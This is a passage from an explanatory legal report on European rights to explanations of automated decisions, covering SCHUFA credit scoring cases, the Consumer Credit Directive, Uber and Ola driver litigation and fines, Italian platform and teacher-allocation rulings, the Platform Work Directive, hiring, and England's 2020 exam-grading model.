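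- why those kinds of data help to predict whether someone will pay;
- which factor had influenced her score most, followed by the others in order;
- how changes in her data would alter the score; and
- why 85.96% counted as a high risk.

The last item matters because the percentage sounds respectable. It means about 86 of every 100 people SCHUFA considers similar to OQ pay as agreed, and 14 do not. If a lender lent €5,000 to each of 100 such people and lost half the money on each of the 14 defaults, it would lose €35,000 out of €500,000, or 7%. OQ could not have known this from the percentage alone.

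TeamBank also used a scorecard SCHUFA built for it. EasyCredit attracts riskier borrowers than ordinary bank loans do, and the scorecard accounted for the bank's past losses on them, so it produced lower scores than SCHUFA's standard scorecard for banks. SCHUFA did mention that easyCredit borrowers default more often. This suggests that OQ might have done better at another bank, but it does not explain why SCHUFA rated her as a high risk among those borrowers.

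The Wiesbaden judges came close to the justification that Górski wants by asking why the data are predictive. However, they let SCHUFA keep its formulas and comparison groups secret. SCHUFA scores people by assigning them to these groups, so OQ would still have to trust that it had put her in the right one.

The court saw no plausible reason for more secrecy than that, since SCHUFA had announced in April 2025 that it would publish the rules of a new score. This argument is not conclusive, because a company that publishes the rules of a new score may still want to protect an old one that lenders continue to use.

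OQ had sued the authority, not SCHUFA, so winning did not directly get her the explanation. The court ordered the authority to act against SCHUFA but, as IHK Saarland's *Newsletter Datenschutz* (2026) notes, let it choose how. The court also allowed an appeal, including one straight to the Federal Administrative Court. Neither a ruling on an appeal nor an improved answer from SCHUFA appears to have been published.

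### What the score would have been without each item

The regional court in Bayreuth had given SCHUFA more precise instructions on 29 April 2025. The claimant had repeatedly tried to borrow €2,500 or €3,000 and told the court that she had only ever been refused, without being given reasons. She said that being unable to get a loan, overdraw her account or pay in instalments made her feel like an outcast.

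The Bayreuth Regional Court found that SCHUFA's answers did not show which information had raised or lowered a woman's scores, or by how much. Its order covered 19 enquiries from banks and other companies between December 2022 and October 2023. For each score, SCHUFA had to state the result, the data it had used, and what the score would have been without each item of data.

The invented scorecard for phone contracts shows how this works. The woman in Linz had 510 points.

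| Item left out | Score | Change |
|---|---|---|
| Missed payment | 570 | +60 |
| Income | 460 | −50 |
| Time at address | 490 | −20 |

She can see that the missed payment lowered her score the most. The court argued that such figures help people avoid behaviour that counts against them. It said a formula would be useless to them but valuable to SCHUFA's competitors.

The judges also anticipated one way the method can mislead. Suppose an agency deducts 60 points for a bad payment record, however many payments were missed. If someone has missed two, leaving out either one doesn't change the score, so both look harmless. The court therefore told SCHUFA to group similar items that have no effect on their own and state what the score would be without the whole group.

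In the table, her single year at the address seems to have helped her, because the table compares it with no time there at all. Compared with five years there, it lowered her score by 80 points. An explanation of this kind should therefore state what the agency substitutes for an item when it leaves that item out.

SCHUFA objected that the information was secret, but the court doubted that anyone could rebuild SCHUFA's system from these answers. The judges thought the company's market position probably depended less on its software than on the many companies that supply it with data. SCHUFA had in any case told the court it intended to give comparable information in future.

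The claimant also won €3,000 in damages. The court accepted that she might not have got the loans even if SCHUFA had followed the rules, so it compensated her for a feeling of powerlessness, not for lost credit. She had asked for at least €5,000 and for several orders that the court refused, and she had to pay three-quarters of the costs of the case.

### Tables of plus and minus signs

The four people whose cases reached the Federal Court of Justice in October 2026 had received more information than OQ. SCHUFA had sent them tables with each score, a rating, the probability that they would pay, and an assessment of each type of data. *Auskunft zum SCHUFA-Score* (Pfitzer, 2026) describes an October 2023 letter to one man, which graded categories such as past payment problems, credit activity and length of credit history on a scale from "++" to "–".

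SCHUFA gave the same bank estimates ranging from 2.13% to 22.43% for the probability that he would pay. The letter did not explain why one figure was more than ten times the other. They may have differed because SCHUFA calculates different scores for different industries and products. In the Bayreuth case, one company received four scores about the claimant on a single day.

The Federal Court of Justice sent the man's case back but held that the table was not enough if a score had been decisive for a refusal. In that case, SCHUFA would have to explain which criteria raise or lower a score and how it weighs the types of data against each other, and address obvious discrepancies such as the diverging scores. The court also rejected SCHUFA's blanket claim that such explanations would reveal a trade secret.

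The duty to explain had two limits. SCHUFA said that it calculates its "base score" only for the person's own information and does not pass it to companies. Pfitzer writes that, if this is true, nobody can demand an explanation of the base score under the GDPR. The court also held that the GDPR does not entitle people to information about a score's *Aussagekraft*, meaning how informative the score is to a lender.

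### When the scoring itself is unlawful

An automated decision can be unlawful even if it is well explained. Article 22 permits such decisions only under its three exceptions, and LG Bayreuth found that SCHUFA met none of them. No contract between the claimant and SCHUFA was at issue, and nobody had argued that she had consented. The court also held that the German scoring rule then in force was not a valid legal basis. According to PPC Land, Austria's data protection authority ruled automated credit scoring unlawful in September 2025. In August, Austria's Federal Administrative Court had ordered the agency KSV1870 to explain the procedures it actually applied.

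Germany has since tried to supply the missing legal basis with section 37a of the Federal Data Protection Act, which permits scoring under certain conditions. The text is in the Bundestag's *Beschlussempfehlung und Bericht des Ausschusses für Recht und Verbraucherschutz* (2026). The section bars agencies from calculating scores with a person's age, sex, name, address data, social media data, payments into and out of their bank account, or the especially sensitive data that the GDPR protects. Bitkom objected to the ban on address data because it has no exceptions.

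The section also restricts which unpaid debts an agency may count. One route requires at least two written reminders, the first sent at least four weeks earlier, and a warning that the debt might be reported to a credit agency. The debtor must also not have disputed the debt, so a person asked to pay someone else's debt can keep it out of the score under this route by disputing it in time.

On request, an agency must disclose the data and criteria it used, the weights of those that influenced the score most, the scores, and who received them. It must also explain the score's informative value (*Aussagekraft*), something the Federal Court of Justice had found the GDPR does not require. People can contest a decision based on a score and have a human decide. The agency only has to keep the necessary information for a year, so anyone who asks later may get an incomplete answer.

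The wording of the new section is likely to be disputed in court. In October 2026 the Federal Court of Justice found the phrases "influence most" and *Aussagekraft* too vague for a court order, but the new section uses both. Claimants will need to ask for something more exact than the statute's words, such as the number of points for each criterion.

The section also does not expressly require that a company has refused the person. This omission would help a couple who want to understand a low score before they apply for a mortgage. But the GDPR lets member states write their own rules only for automated decisions. The consumer federation vzbv had warned in *Verbrauchergerechtes Bonitäts-Scoring* (2025) that a German law could therefore cover only scores that are decisive for a contract. SCHUFA might use that argument against anyone who has not yet been refused.

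### SCHUFA's twelve criteria

SCHUFA introduced its redesigned score in March 2026. According to Blasek, the company had previously used more than 250 criteria for six different industry scores. The new score uses twelve, including missed payments, the age of the oldest credit card, the time a person has lived at the current address and recent enquiries from companies. SCHUFA publishes how many points each answer earns, so people can check the total.

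This goes beyond what the courts have required. A person can work out how a correction would change their score without writing to anyone, and can spot arithmetical mistakes. Outsiders can also calculate and compare scores for invented people, which nobody could do with individual letters about a secret model. For example, a 22-year-old cannot have held a credit card for fifteen years, so anyone can see that counting the age of the oldest card favours older people, even though the score does not use age directly.

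The consumer advice centres nevertheless received complaints from March to May. vzbv's *Der neue SCHUFA-Score* (2026) collects striking cases but cannot show how common they are. Some people's ratings fell from "excellent" to "acceptable" although nothing in their finances had changed. One man with more than €300,000 in savings and no debts scored 695. Others lost points for moving house or switching to a cheaper bank.

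Many of these people could see their points but objected to the rule behind them. One asked what his flat had to do with his finances. SCHUFA had answered this in the Bayreuth case, saying that people who move often are more likely to be unreachable by creditors or to fail to pay. The explanation should include that reason, whether or not it is a good one.

Other complaints concerned SCHUFA's replies. It answered some people's specific questions with general remarks, and one man who had written in early April had heard nothing by 3 May. Another wanted to correct the age of his address. SCHUFA would do so only if he produced a registration certificate, which he had to pay for, and it did not tell him where the wrong date had come from.

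The address criterion may have a legal problem as well. Section 37a forbids the use of "address data" but does not define the term. LG Bayreuth doubted that the same words in the claimant's application covered the number of her previous addresses, and SCHUFA could similarly argue that they do not cover the time a person has spent at their current address. If a court rejected that argument, SCHUFA would have to drop the criterion, which is one of its twelve.

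Refused applicants also cannot tell from the new score how the lender used it. vzbv wants any company that rejects a customer or offers worse terms because of a score to disclose the score, the agency and the part the score played. Without that, an applicant who knows he has 695 points still does not know whether the lender required 700 or 800. He also may not know which score the lender saw, since the new model is due to replace the current standard only by the end of 2028, according to the news site ad-hocnews (2026). In a question to the government published by the Bundestag (2026), members of parliament argued more broadly that people still depended on assessments they could hardly follow.

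### Whether the law produced the new score

SCHUFA says it began its campaign for more transparency in 2022, before the Court of Justice first ruled against it. According to Blasek, SCHUFA attributes the campaign to a new chief executive and to a government advisory council's 2018 recommendations on consumer affairs. It took smaller steps first, including a score simulator and an app called bonify.

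The dates only partly support SCHUFA's account. OQ had complained in 2018, and the Wiesbaden court had referred her case to the Court of Justice in October 2021, so by 2022 the company knew it might lose. It announced the new score in April 2025, less than two months after the judgment in *Dun & Bradstreet Austria*. SCHUFA itself described more than 100 of the old criteria as partly hard to explain, and keeping them would have become expensive once every refused applicant could ask what they meant.

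But no court had told SCHUFA to build a simpler model or publish its points. It could have explained the old scores better in its letters, as OQ and the Bayreuth claimant had asked. Instead it resisted in court until October 2026 while advertising the new score as transparent. SCHUFA may also have had a commercial motive, since its results for 2025 reported strong growth in subscription products alongside the launch of a "SCHUFA account" (SCHUFA, 2026). Most likely, public criticism started the redesign and the court cases made it urgent.

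### What the Consumer Credit Directive adds

Since 20 November 2026, the EU's revised Consumer Credit Directive has given borrowers a separate right to an explanation. Article 18(8) applies whenever a lender's assessment of creditworthiness "involves" automated processing of personal data. The consumer can then ask the lender for human intervention, which consists of three rights:

1. to get a clear and comprehensible explanation of the assessment, including the logic and risks of the automated processing, its significance and its effects on the decision;
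2. to express a point of view; and
3. to have the lender review both the assessment and the decision on the loan.

Most of this resembles Articles 15 and 22 of the GDPR, but the word "involves" makes the directive's right much broader. If a loan officer genuinely weighs an applicant's score before refusing the loan, the applicant has no right to an explanation of the logic under the GDPR, but does under the directive, because software produced part of the assessment. The lender therefore cannot avoid the duty to explain by adding a nominal reviewer, and the applicant does not have to prove that the score was decisive.

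The directive, however, covers only consumer credit, so it would not have helped CK with an ordinary phone contract. In Germany it also leaves out some interest-free purchases on invoice. Under the Bundestag text, the rules do not apply if the seller gives customers up to 50 days to pay, no third party provides the credit, and the charges for late payment are low. For large online sellers the limit is 14 days.

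The right also applies against the lender, not the agency. OQ would now ask TeamBank to explain its assessment, including the part SCHUFA's score played. TeamBank could do so only if SCHUFA told it enough about the score, and Article 18(8) does not oblige SCHUFA to do that. A lender that buys scores will have to secure that information in its contract with the agency.

Górski considers Article 18(8) the main provision on explaining credit assessments, because the right to an explanation in the EU's AI Act applies only where no other EU law already provides one. He reads it as requiring legal and factual reasons as well as a technical account. Article 18(8) refers to the assessment as a whole, not just the software, which gives his reading some support, but no court has yet had time to rule on it.

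Member states had to write the directive into national law by 20 November 2025. France did so by an ordinance in September 2025. Germany missed the deadline. A committee recommended the German bill only in April 2026, but the law was in place when the rules began to apply. The Netherlands still had only a draft in April 2026. Where a state has no law in force, a consumer generally cannot enforce the directive against a private bank and has to rely on the GDPR.

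The Dutch data protection authority, the Autoriteit Persoonsgegevens, doubted that the country needed the new article. Its advice on the draft, *Wetgevingstoets concept voor implementatie herziene richtlijn consumentenkrediet* (2026), observed that the SCHUFA judgment had already brought automated credit assessments under the GDPR. The authority was concerned that two sets of rights in slightly different words might confuse lenders, so it suggested deleting the article or explaining how the two sets fit together.

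The second suggestion is better. Deleting the article would leave out applicants whose files a loan officer has genuinely considered, and the Netherlands would not have implemented the directive for them. The explanatory notes could instead state that lenders should give the same explanation whether software refused the loan by itself or an employee made the final decision.

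## Work: hiring, pay and dismissal by software

Ride-hailing drivers have brought the best-documented European cases on explaining automated decisions at work. An app picks their passengers, sets their fares and can lock them out. Drivers sued Uber and its Indian rival Ola in Amsterdam because both companies dealt with them through Dutch subsidiaries.

Most of these drivers worked in the United Kingdom and belonged to the App Drivers & Couriers Union (ADCU); one worked in Portugal. Worker Info Exchange, a group that campaigns for workers' data rights, supported them. By the time of the appeals, six drivers wanted their data from Uber and the logic behind its ride matching, fares and ratings. Three wanted similar information from Ola about ride allocation, fraud scores and earnings profiles. Four wanted to know why Uber had closed their accounts for alleged fraud.

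The drivers could also use the answers to show how closely the apps managed them, which would strengthen their claim to be employees, and to help work out the minimum wage they were owed. Ola called this an abuse of the right of access. The court disagreed, according to UK Human Rights Blog's *The providers of 'Ride Hailing apps' and their drivers* (2021), because people do not have to give a reason for an access request.

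### The judgments of March 2021

On 11 March 2021 the Amsterdam District Court ordered an explanation of only one system, the Ola software that could declare a ride invalid and deduct money from the driver's earnings without an employee looking at the case first. The court held that this was an automated decision because it affected the driver's rights under the contract with Ola. Ola had to disclose the "main assessment criteria and their role" in the decision, so that the driver could check whether the deduction was correct and lawful. In *The Ola & Uber judgments*, Gellert, van Bekkum and Zuiderveen Borgesius (2021) wrote that they believed no European court had recognised a right to an explanation under the GDPR before.

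The drivers lost on ride allocation because the court found they had not shown that it affected them significantly. The court also refused their request about Uber's fares, but it ordered both companies to hand over anonymised passenger ratings. Ola also had to provide the data behind its fraud probability scores and earnings profiles, and name the segments into which it had sorted the drivers. A driver could therefore find out that Ola had put him in a low-earning group and correct any wrong data, but he would not learn how the grouping affected his next shift.

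In the deactivation case, Uber told the court that its software only flagged possible fraud and that an "Operational Risk team" then decided whether to close the account. The drivers did not contest this, and under Dutch civil procedure courts treat an uncontested statement as proven. The court therefore concluded that humans had made the decisions and that Uber did not have to explain the logic.

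A month later, the same court issued a default judgment that seemed to hold the opposite. UK Human Rights Blog's *Amsterdam Court orders reinstatement of Uber drivers dismissed by algorithm* (2021) reports that the court treated Uber's deactivations as automated decisions and ordered the company to take the drivers back. Uber had not appeared in court to defend itself, so the judgment is poor evidence of how Uber's review worked.

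### The appeal rulings of April 2023

On 4 April 2023 the Amsterdam Court of Appeal reversed most of the March results.

| System | District Court, March 2021 | Court of Appeal, April 2023 |
|---|---|---|
| Uber: deactivation for alleged fraud | Humans decided; no explanation | Automated for three of four drivers; Uber must explain |
| Uber: matching drivers and passengers | No significant effect shown | Automated; Uber must explain |
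| Uber: fares set in advance | Request refused | Automated; Uber must explain |
| Uber: ratings | Anonymised ratings data only | Automated, according to the drivers' lawyer; Uber must explain |
| Ola: fraud probability score | Underlying data only | Automated; Ola must explain |
| Ola: earnings profile | Underlying data only | Automated; Ola must explain |
| Ola: ride allocation | No significant effect shown | Automated; Ola must explain |

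The two courts differed most on pay. The Court of Appeal considered the fares together rather than one by one, and TaxiPoint's *Uber and Ola Cabs lose fresh data rights ruling* quotes its description of them as "successive decisions, each with financial consequences". A single fare rarely changes anybody's life, so it is hard to call its calculation a significant decision. But if a pricing system starts paying 50 cents less per ride, a driver who completes 60 rides a week loses €30 a week, or €1,500 over a working year of 50 weeks. The court's approach is sound, because otherwise a company could avoid the duty to explain by splitting one large decision about income into thousands of small ones.

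The drivers now disputed Uber's account of how it reviewed deactivations. Uber said that its fraud software applied dozens of rules and that two members of its risk team in Kraków then checked each case. Its protocols required them to consider facts beyond the software's output. The court thought their involvement was hardly more than a "purely symbolic act". Uber had not shown what qualifications the employees had or how they had influenced the result, and it had not given three of the drivers a chance to reply.

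Uber won against the fourth driver. BDK Advokati's *Uber judgment* explains that Uber had interviewed this driver before the deactivation, which persuaded the court that a human had been involved. This driver's deactivation message was also the only one of the four that described the conduct Uber objected to. An interview is reasonable evidence of human judgment, though an employee can interview a driver and still just follow the software's recommendation. A stricter test would have been how often the team decided against the software after such interviews.

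The Court of Appeal held that the duty to explain covers only automated decisions as defined in Article 22. It admitted that the Dutch text of Article 15(1)(h), read literally, could go further, but it preferred the English and French versions. Metikoš (2023), in *Leg het me nog één keer uit* ("Explain it to me one more time"), replied that those versions can also be read more broadly. Metikoš hoped that a broader Austrian reading from 2020 would prevail across Europe, but Austria's Supreme Administrative Court has since rejected it.

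The companies had to disclose the factors they considered and the weight of each "on an aggregate level", and the information had to be complete enough for drivers to understand the reasons for the decision. The court took both requirements from the regulators' 2018 guidelines and, like the guidelines, did not resolve the conflict between average weights and individual reasons.

Both companies also invoked trade secrets. The court held that withholding everything was neither proportionate nor necessary, because the companies could disclose some of the information. In the deactivation case, it added that the GDPR's exception for other people's rights limits only the right to a copy of one's data, not the right to information about automated decisions. That second argument no longer holds after *Dun & Bradstreet Austria*, which allowed trade secrets to limit the explanation itself.

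### A penalty of €4,000 a day

In the case about matching, fares and ratings, the Court of Appeal gave Uber one month to comply and set a financial penalty for delay, according to WageIndicator's *April 2023*. The order to explain the deactivations also carried a penalty, and in October 2023 the drivers returned to the District Court to collect it.

On 5 October the court ruled that Uber had failed to comply in the cases of two drivers, one British and one Portuguese. The penalty, which was growing by €4,000 a day with no upper limit, had reached €584,000, equivalent to 146 days of default. *Uber ordered to pay €584,000 in penalties for failure to comply*, by the union ADCU, reports that Uber had sent the drivers more detail about the review in Kraków, which the Court of Appeal had already dismissed as symbolic, but nothing about the automated part of the decision. Uber also argued again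 that the decisions were not automated. The judge suggested that Uber might be "deliberately trying to withhold certain information" to protect its business model.

Silicon Republic's *Uber fined for failing to explain AI firing of drivers* (2023) reports that the court found Uber's explanation to a third driver sufficient. Uber could therefore adequately explain a fraud decision when it chose to, which weakens its argument that secrecy prevented it from doing so for the other two drivers.

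Neither company appears to have published what it eventually told the drivers, and no later ruling on the penalty seems to be public. The €584,000 penalty shows that a court can make it expensive for a company to withhold an explanation, but by then the two drivers had won an appeal and gone back to court, and they still had no explanation.

### The French complaint and the €825 million fine

Unlike the British drivers, who sued, French drivers went to a regulator. In 2020 the Ligue des droits de l'Homme, a French human rights organisation, filed a complaint with the CNIL, the French data protection authority, on behalf of 171 Uber drivers, and expanded it in 2021. The Dutch authority, the Autoriteit Persoonsgegevens (AP), led the investigation because Uber has its European headquarters in the Netherlands.

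The complaint had already led to two fines. CNIL's *Automated decisions* (2026) lists one of €10 million in December 2023 for failing to inform drivers properly and one of €290 million in July 2024 for transferring their data outside the EU. The Autoriteit Persoonsgegevens (2023) decision on the first fine dealt partly with how easily drivers could reach the digital form for access requests.

On 21 August 2026 the AP announced a third fine, of €824,990,000. Only Ireland's €1.2 billion fine on Meta in 2023 was larger among penalties under the GDPR. The European Data Protection Board's *Dutch DPA fines Uber EUR 824 990 000 for unlawful automated decision-making* summarises the decision, which covers events from 2018 to 2022. In those years, the AP found, Uber's software

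- suspended drivers temporarily when it suspected fraud;
- suspended drivers temporarily when their customer ratings were too low; and
- removed drivers permanently when their ratings stayed low.

Uber's software flagged some drivers for suspected fraud, such as taking unnecessary detours to raise the fare or accepting trips they did not mean to complete, according to Sterling's Reuters report, *Exclusive-Dutch regulator fines Uber $966 million for automating driver suspensions*. Drivers earned nothing through Uber while their accounts were blocked. The AP found that Uber has since stopped the infringements.

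### Automation and information in the Uber decision

Most of the AP's public statement is about automation. The AP found that Uber had breached Article 22 by letting software cut off drivers' income with no human involved. Even a full explanation to every suspended driver would not have cured that breach, because the AP required a human assessment.

The finding about information rests on Article 13, which requires a general explanation in advance. Uber had told drivers too little about its automated decisions. The Board's summary does not list Article 15, under which a suspended driver can ask why the software picked him. The fine therefore adds little to the law on individual explanations, and the Court of Appeal's 2023 rulings remain the better guide to what Uber must tell a driver who asks.

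The AP did not divide the fine between the two infringements, so it is unclear how much of it was for the missing information. Uber's size accounts for much of the total. PPC Land puts the company's worldwide turnover in 2025 at about €44.5 billion, which allows a maximum fine of roughly €1.78 billion. The AP imposed a little less than half of that.

Uber has appealed. It calls the fine disproportionate and makes three points in its defence:

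- Suspensions for suspected fraud were usually brief.
- It never closed an account permanently over fraud without human review.
- It has never automated permanent deactivations at all, including those for low ratings.

Only the last of these contradicts the AP's findings, and an appeal court can check it against Uber's records. The Next Web's *Uber is fined 825 million euros over automated driver suspensions* noted in August that neither side had published the full decision, so outsiders could not compare the evidence. The statement about fraud reviews does not address the AP's objection, which was to temporary suspensions for fraud, not permanent ones. That statement matters more in the British drivers' lawsuits, because those drivers permanently lost their accounts after the team in Kraków looked at their cases.

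Uber also says that only 126 drivers in Europe lost their accounts over low ratings in 2021. That figure, even if correct, covers one year out of five and excludes temporary suspensions. The AP has not published a total. A suspension of a few hours may be a nuisance, but one of two weeks can leave a driver unable to pay the rent. The number and length of suspensions would therefore help in judging whether the fine is proportionate.

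The drivers receive none of the €825 million. PersonalData.io, a Swiss digital rights group that helped the French drivers request their data, told Reuters that it was preparing a class action for compensation. A separate class action began in Amsterdam on 2 September 2026. According to Digital Freedom Fund's *Secret algorithms and hidden data flows violating rights of "gig workers"*, Worker Info Exchange leads it for drivers from the UK, the Netherlands and other countries, who allege that Uber unlawfully uses automated decisions to set pay and allocate work. This claim goes further than the drivers' earlier requests to know how the software sets their pay, because it argues that software alone should not set it. Research that Worker Info Exchange published with the University of Oxford in 2025 found that Uber's variable pricing had lowered drivers' pay and raised the company's commission.

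### Italian riders and the score that decided their shifts

Italy's data protection authority, the Garante, fined two food delivery platforms in the summer of 2021, five years before the Uber fine. It fined Foodinho, the Italian subsidiary of the Spanish company Glovo, €2.6 million and Deliveroo's Italian subsidiary €2.5 million.

Foodinho gave each rider a score based partly on customer feedback and past performance. Riders with higher scores could book shifts earlier, so those with low scores had to choose from what was left. The Garante found that the company had not explained the system properly. The company also had no procedure for riders to reach a human being, give their side or contest the result. The Deliveroo case similarly concerned poor information about how software managed riders' orders and shifts.

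A shift system of this kind harms people without issuing a refusal. A rider who finds only Tuesday afternoons free gets no letter saying that his score was too low, so he may never think to ask for an explanation. The Garante could examine the whole system on its own initiative, without waiting for a rider to identify a decision.

The Garante fined Foodinho again in November 2024, for €5 million. The investigation followed the death of a young rider in a road accident in Florence in 2022, while he was making a delivery. After his death, the company sent him an automatic message saying it had deactivated his account for breaching its terms. A standard sentence about "terms and conditions" gives riders no specific reason to contest. Among other measures, the Garante ordered Foodinho to rewrite the messages it sends when it blocks or deactivates riders.

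### The teachers whom software sent across Italy

Public employers use such systems too. After a school reform in 2015, Italy's education ministry used software to assign teachers to posts throughout the country. Some teachers got posts in provinces far from home, could not see how the program had treated their preferences, and sued.

The Council of State, Italy's highest administrative court, ruled for teachers in April 2019 and again in December. It did not object to using software for a large, repetitive task, and accepted that a program could be quicker and more consistent than officials. But it treated the algorithm as an administrative rule, which the people affected must be able to know and a judge must be able to review. The April ruling required the ministry to disclose who had designed the program, how it reached a decision, what priorities it followed and which data it used. Any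 technical formula had to come with an explanation that translated it into the legal rule behind it.

In December the court drew three principles from European law. People must be able to learn that an automated decision exists and understand its logic, a person must be able to check and correct the result, and the software must not discriminate. The court also rejected the argument that the program's developers were entitled to secrecy. It reasoned that companies that supply tools for exercising public power accept the transparency that comes with that power.

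These rulings demand more than *Dun & Bradstreet Austria* did six years later. The Court of Justice let a private credit agency keep its full formula secret, while the Council of State required the ministry to disclose the rule and explain it in plain terms. The difference makes sense because a ministry has no competitors who might copy its staffing rules, and Italian law already required public bodies to give reasons for their decisions. The assignments also took place before the GDPR applied, so the Council of State used the regulation to support principles of Italian administrative law. The teachers' cases are therefore strong authority against an Italian ministry but much weaker against a company such as Uber.

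### Written reasons under the Platform Work Directive

The EU adopted the Platform Work Directive in October 2024 and gave member states until 2 December 2026 to write it into national law. It covers companies that organise work through an app or website, such as ride-hailing and delivery platforms. Its rules on software protect self-employed people as well as employees, so drivers can rely on those rules without first proving that they are employees.

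Under Article 11 of the EU's Platform Work Directive, a platform must explain any decision that an automated system has taken or supported if it significantly affects the worker. The explanation can be oral or written, but the platform must give it without undue delay and in plain language, and must name a contact person who can discuss the decision. If the platform restricts, suspends or closes an account, refuses to pay for completed work, or decides on the worker's contractual status, it must give the worker written reasons no later than the day the decision takes effect.

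A worker who disagrees can ask for a review, and the platform has two weeks to give a precise written answer. If the decision infringed the worker's rights, the platform must correct it or, where that is no longer possible, pay adequate compensation. Article 10 also requires a human being to take any decision to restrict, suspend or terminate an account.

Three of the four drivers in the Uber deactivation case received messages with no details of the alleged fraud. Under the directive, Uber would have had to give each of them written reasons immediately. The driver who lost because of the interview would have had the same right, since software had at least supported that decision. None of the four would have needed to prove what the team in Kraków did.

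The directive also requires platforms to tell workers and their representatives in advance how their systems work, including the main factors and their relative importance. A union can then study the pricing rules on behalf of thousands of drivers, which partly answers Edwards and Veale's complaint that explanations leave all the work to the individual.

The Platform Work Directive covers only labour platforms. A supermarket that schedules its cashiers with software is not one, so the cashiers have only the GDPR and national employment law. The directive also does not apply to drivers working in the UK, because the UK has left the EU. In a member state that missed the December deadline for writing the directive into national law, a driver generally cannot enforce it against a private company, as with the Consumer Credit Directive.

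### Why rejected job applicants rarely sue

Recital 71 mentions online recruitment, but there are hardly any published rulings on the right to an explanation in hiring, far fewer than in credit or platform work.

One reason is that applicants seldom know whether software rejected them. Suppose an employer receives 400 applications for one post. Its software ranks them, and a recruiter reads only the top 20. The other 380 applicants get a polite email saying that the standard was high. A refused borrower may at least find a recent query from a credit agency in their file, but these applicants have nothing to suggest that software ruled them out before anyone read their applications.

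The law's definition of an automated decision is another obstacle. The employer can say that a recruiter chose whom to invite and used the ranking only as an aid. This is hardly true for the person ranked 350th, because the recruiter never opened that person's file. If the ranking came from an outside supplier, the applicant could rely on the *SCHUFA* judgment and argue that the ranking was itself the decision. That argument is harder when the employer runs its own software.

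Lawsuits also need money and organisation. The drivers had a union, a campaign group and colleagues with the same complaint, and the Digital Freedom Fund awarded Worker Info Exchange grants of about €187,000 for research and litigation. Rejected applicants do not know each other, and by the time a court could rule, someone else would have held the job for years. Most would rather spend their time applying elsewhere than suing.

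EU equality law does not entitle rejected applicants to know whom the employer hired or on what criteria. The Court of Justice held this in *Meister* (2012), a case brought by a Russian-born engineer who suspected discrimination after a company twice rejected her for the same kind of post without an interview. The Court also held that a national court could count an employer's refusal to disclose anything as one sign of discrimination. The GDPR might give an applicant more information today, but only if she can show that the decision was automated.

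The EU's AI Act treats recruitment software as high-risk, and the European Data Protection Board has chosen automated recruitment as the topic of its 2027 coordinated enforcement action. Each year, participating national authorities examine one topic (in 2024, the right of access) through questionnaires or formal investigations, then compare their findings.

This method suits hiring because an authority can act without waiting for a complaint from someone who knows that software rejected them. It can ask the employer with 400 applicants for its ranking, the criteria behind it and the log of which files the recruiter opened. If the log shows that the recruiter opened no files ranked below 20, the employer will find it hard to argue that a person rejected the other 380 applicants.

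## Education: grades, admissions and student grants

Education has produced some of Europe's most public disputes about automated decisions but few rulings under the GDPR. Most of the organisations involved are public bodies. Statutes authorise some of their automated decisions, which brings those decisions under one of Article 22's exceptions, and students who object can usually appeal within the system or go to an administrative court. Students who need a university place in September also cannot wait years for a judgment on what Article 15 means.

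### How England's exam model turned a ranking into a grade

A-level exams decide most university places in England. The government cancelled them in March 2020 because of the pandemic and had the exam boards calculate grades instead, using a statistical model from Ofqual, the exams regulator. The United Kingdom had left the EU by then, but the GDPR still applied there until the end of the year.

For each subject, teachers submitted the grade they thought each student would have achieved, and ranked the students from strongest to weakest. For large classes, the model used the ranking but not the teachers' grades. It predicted how many students at the school would have achieved each grade, then assigned those grades in rank order.

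Ofqual's *Awarding GCSE, AS, A level, advanced extension awards and extended project qualifications* (2020) works through an example with 35 students. In the three previous years, 42.7% of the school's students in the subject had achieved a B or better. The model compared the earlier students with the new ones by their GCSE results, from exams taken at 16. On national patterns, 38.3% of the earlier group and 43.7% of the 2020 group should have reached a B. The new group therefore looked stronger by 5.4 percentage points. The model added 89% of that difference, because only 89% of the 2020 students had GCSE results it could use:

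> 42.7 + 0.89 × (43.7 − 38.3) = 47.5%

That is 16.6 out of 35 students, which the model rounded to 17. The student ranked 17th received a B and the student ranked 18th received a C, even if their teachers had given both a B.

These grades were still provisional. The exam boards placed all students on a national scale with 100 notional marks per grade, and moved the grade boundaries to keep national results close to the statistical prediction. By Ofqual's formula, the student in 17th place would have been less than two marks above the boundary for a B. A small rise in that boundary could have lowered her grade to a C.

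Where a school had fewer than about 15 students in a subject, the model gave more weight to the teachers' grades, which were generally optimistic. This favoured subjects that few people take. Among students with usable GCSE results, the share awarded an A or better in Latin was 19.7 percentage points above the statistical prediction, compared with 0.5 points in psychology.

The process lowered 39.1% of 718,276 A-level grades and raised 2.2%. Ofqual had good reason to adjust the grades, because using teachers' grades alone would have increased the share of results at B or above from 51.1% in 2019 to 65% and put students with cautious teachers at a disadvantage to those with generous ones. But Carr (2020) reported in *A-level results 2020 poorer pupils see greater drop in calculated grades* that grades fell further for pupils from poorer backgrounds, although Ofqual found "no evidence" of bias.

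### Why Ofqual denied that the decision was automated

In its privacy impact statement, Ofqual (2020) argued that Article 22 did not apply because people were involved at the start and end of the process. Teachers supplied the grades and rankings, and exam board officers checked the results before signing them off. Ofqual also argued that the model profiled schools, not individual candidates.

The ranking is the strongest support for this argument, because teachers who knew the students' work had carefully judged each one, and the model never changed the order. But under the regulators' 2018 guidelines, human involvement counts only if the person has the authority to change the decision. The teachers could not change the final grade, so their ranking looks more like input data, comparable to the salary on a loan form. The exam board officers had that authority, but they checked results by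 subject, and by school where something looked odd. Ofqual did not describe anyone considering whether a particular student deserved a B.

The point about profiling schools is weaker still, since the school's profile determined which grades its students could get.

The Information Commissioner's Office (ICO), the British data protection authority, did not test the argument before results came out. In a statement quoted in Mishcon de Reya's *Potential data protection challenges to A-level results*, it relayed Ofqual's position that "automated decision making does not take place when the standardisation model is applied". The law firm thought this conflicted with Ofqual's own reference to "automated elements". Both can be true, because a process can have automated elements without being solely automated, but the ICO did not examine in its statement whether the process was partly or solely automated.

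### What students were told, and what they could challenge

Ofqual's *Privacy notice* (2020), updated in May, listed the types of data it was using, such as earlier results and student characteristics, but did not mention automated decisions or describe a model. In July, Ofqual's *Student guide to post-16 qualifications results* (2020) gave a much better general explanation, with a diagram showing how the exam boards would combine the ranking with the school's past results. Ofqual published the full formula on results day, 13 August, in a report of more than 300 pages.

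One sentence could have explained a student's grade: "Your teachers ranked you 18th out of 35, and your school had 17 grades of B or better to give." Students had trouble getting even their rank before results day. Schools could not reveal teachers' grades before then either. According to Tes' *Teachers won't have to reveal GCSE grade info, says ICO*, an exemption for exam scripts also let schools delay answering access requests until the results were out. Requests made afterwards had the usual one-month deadline.

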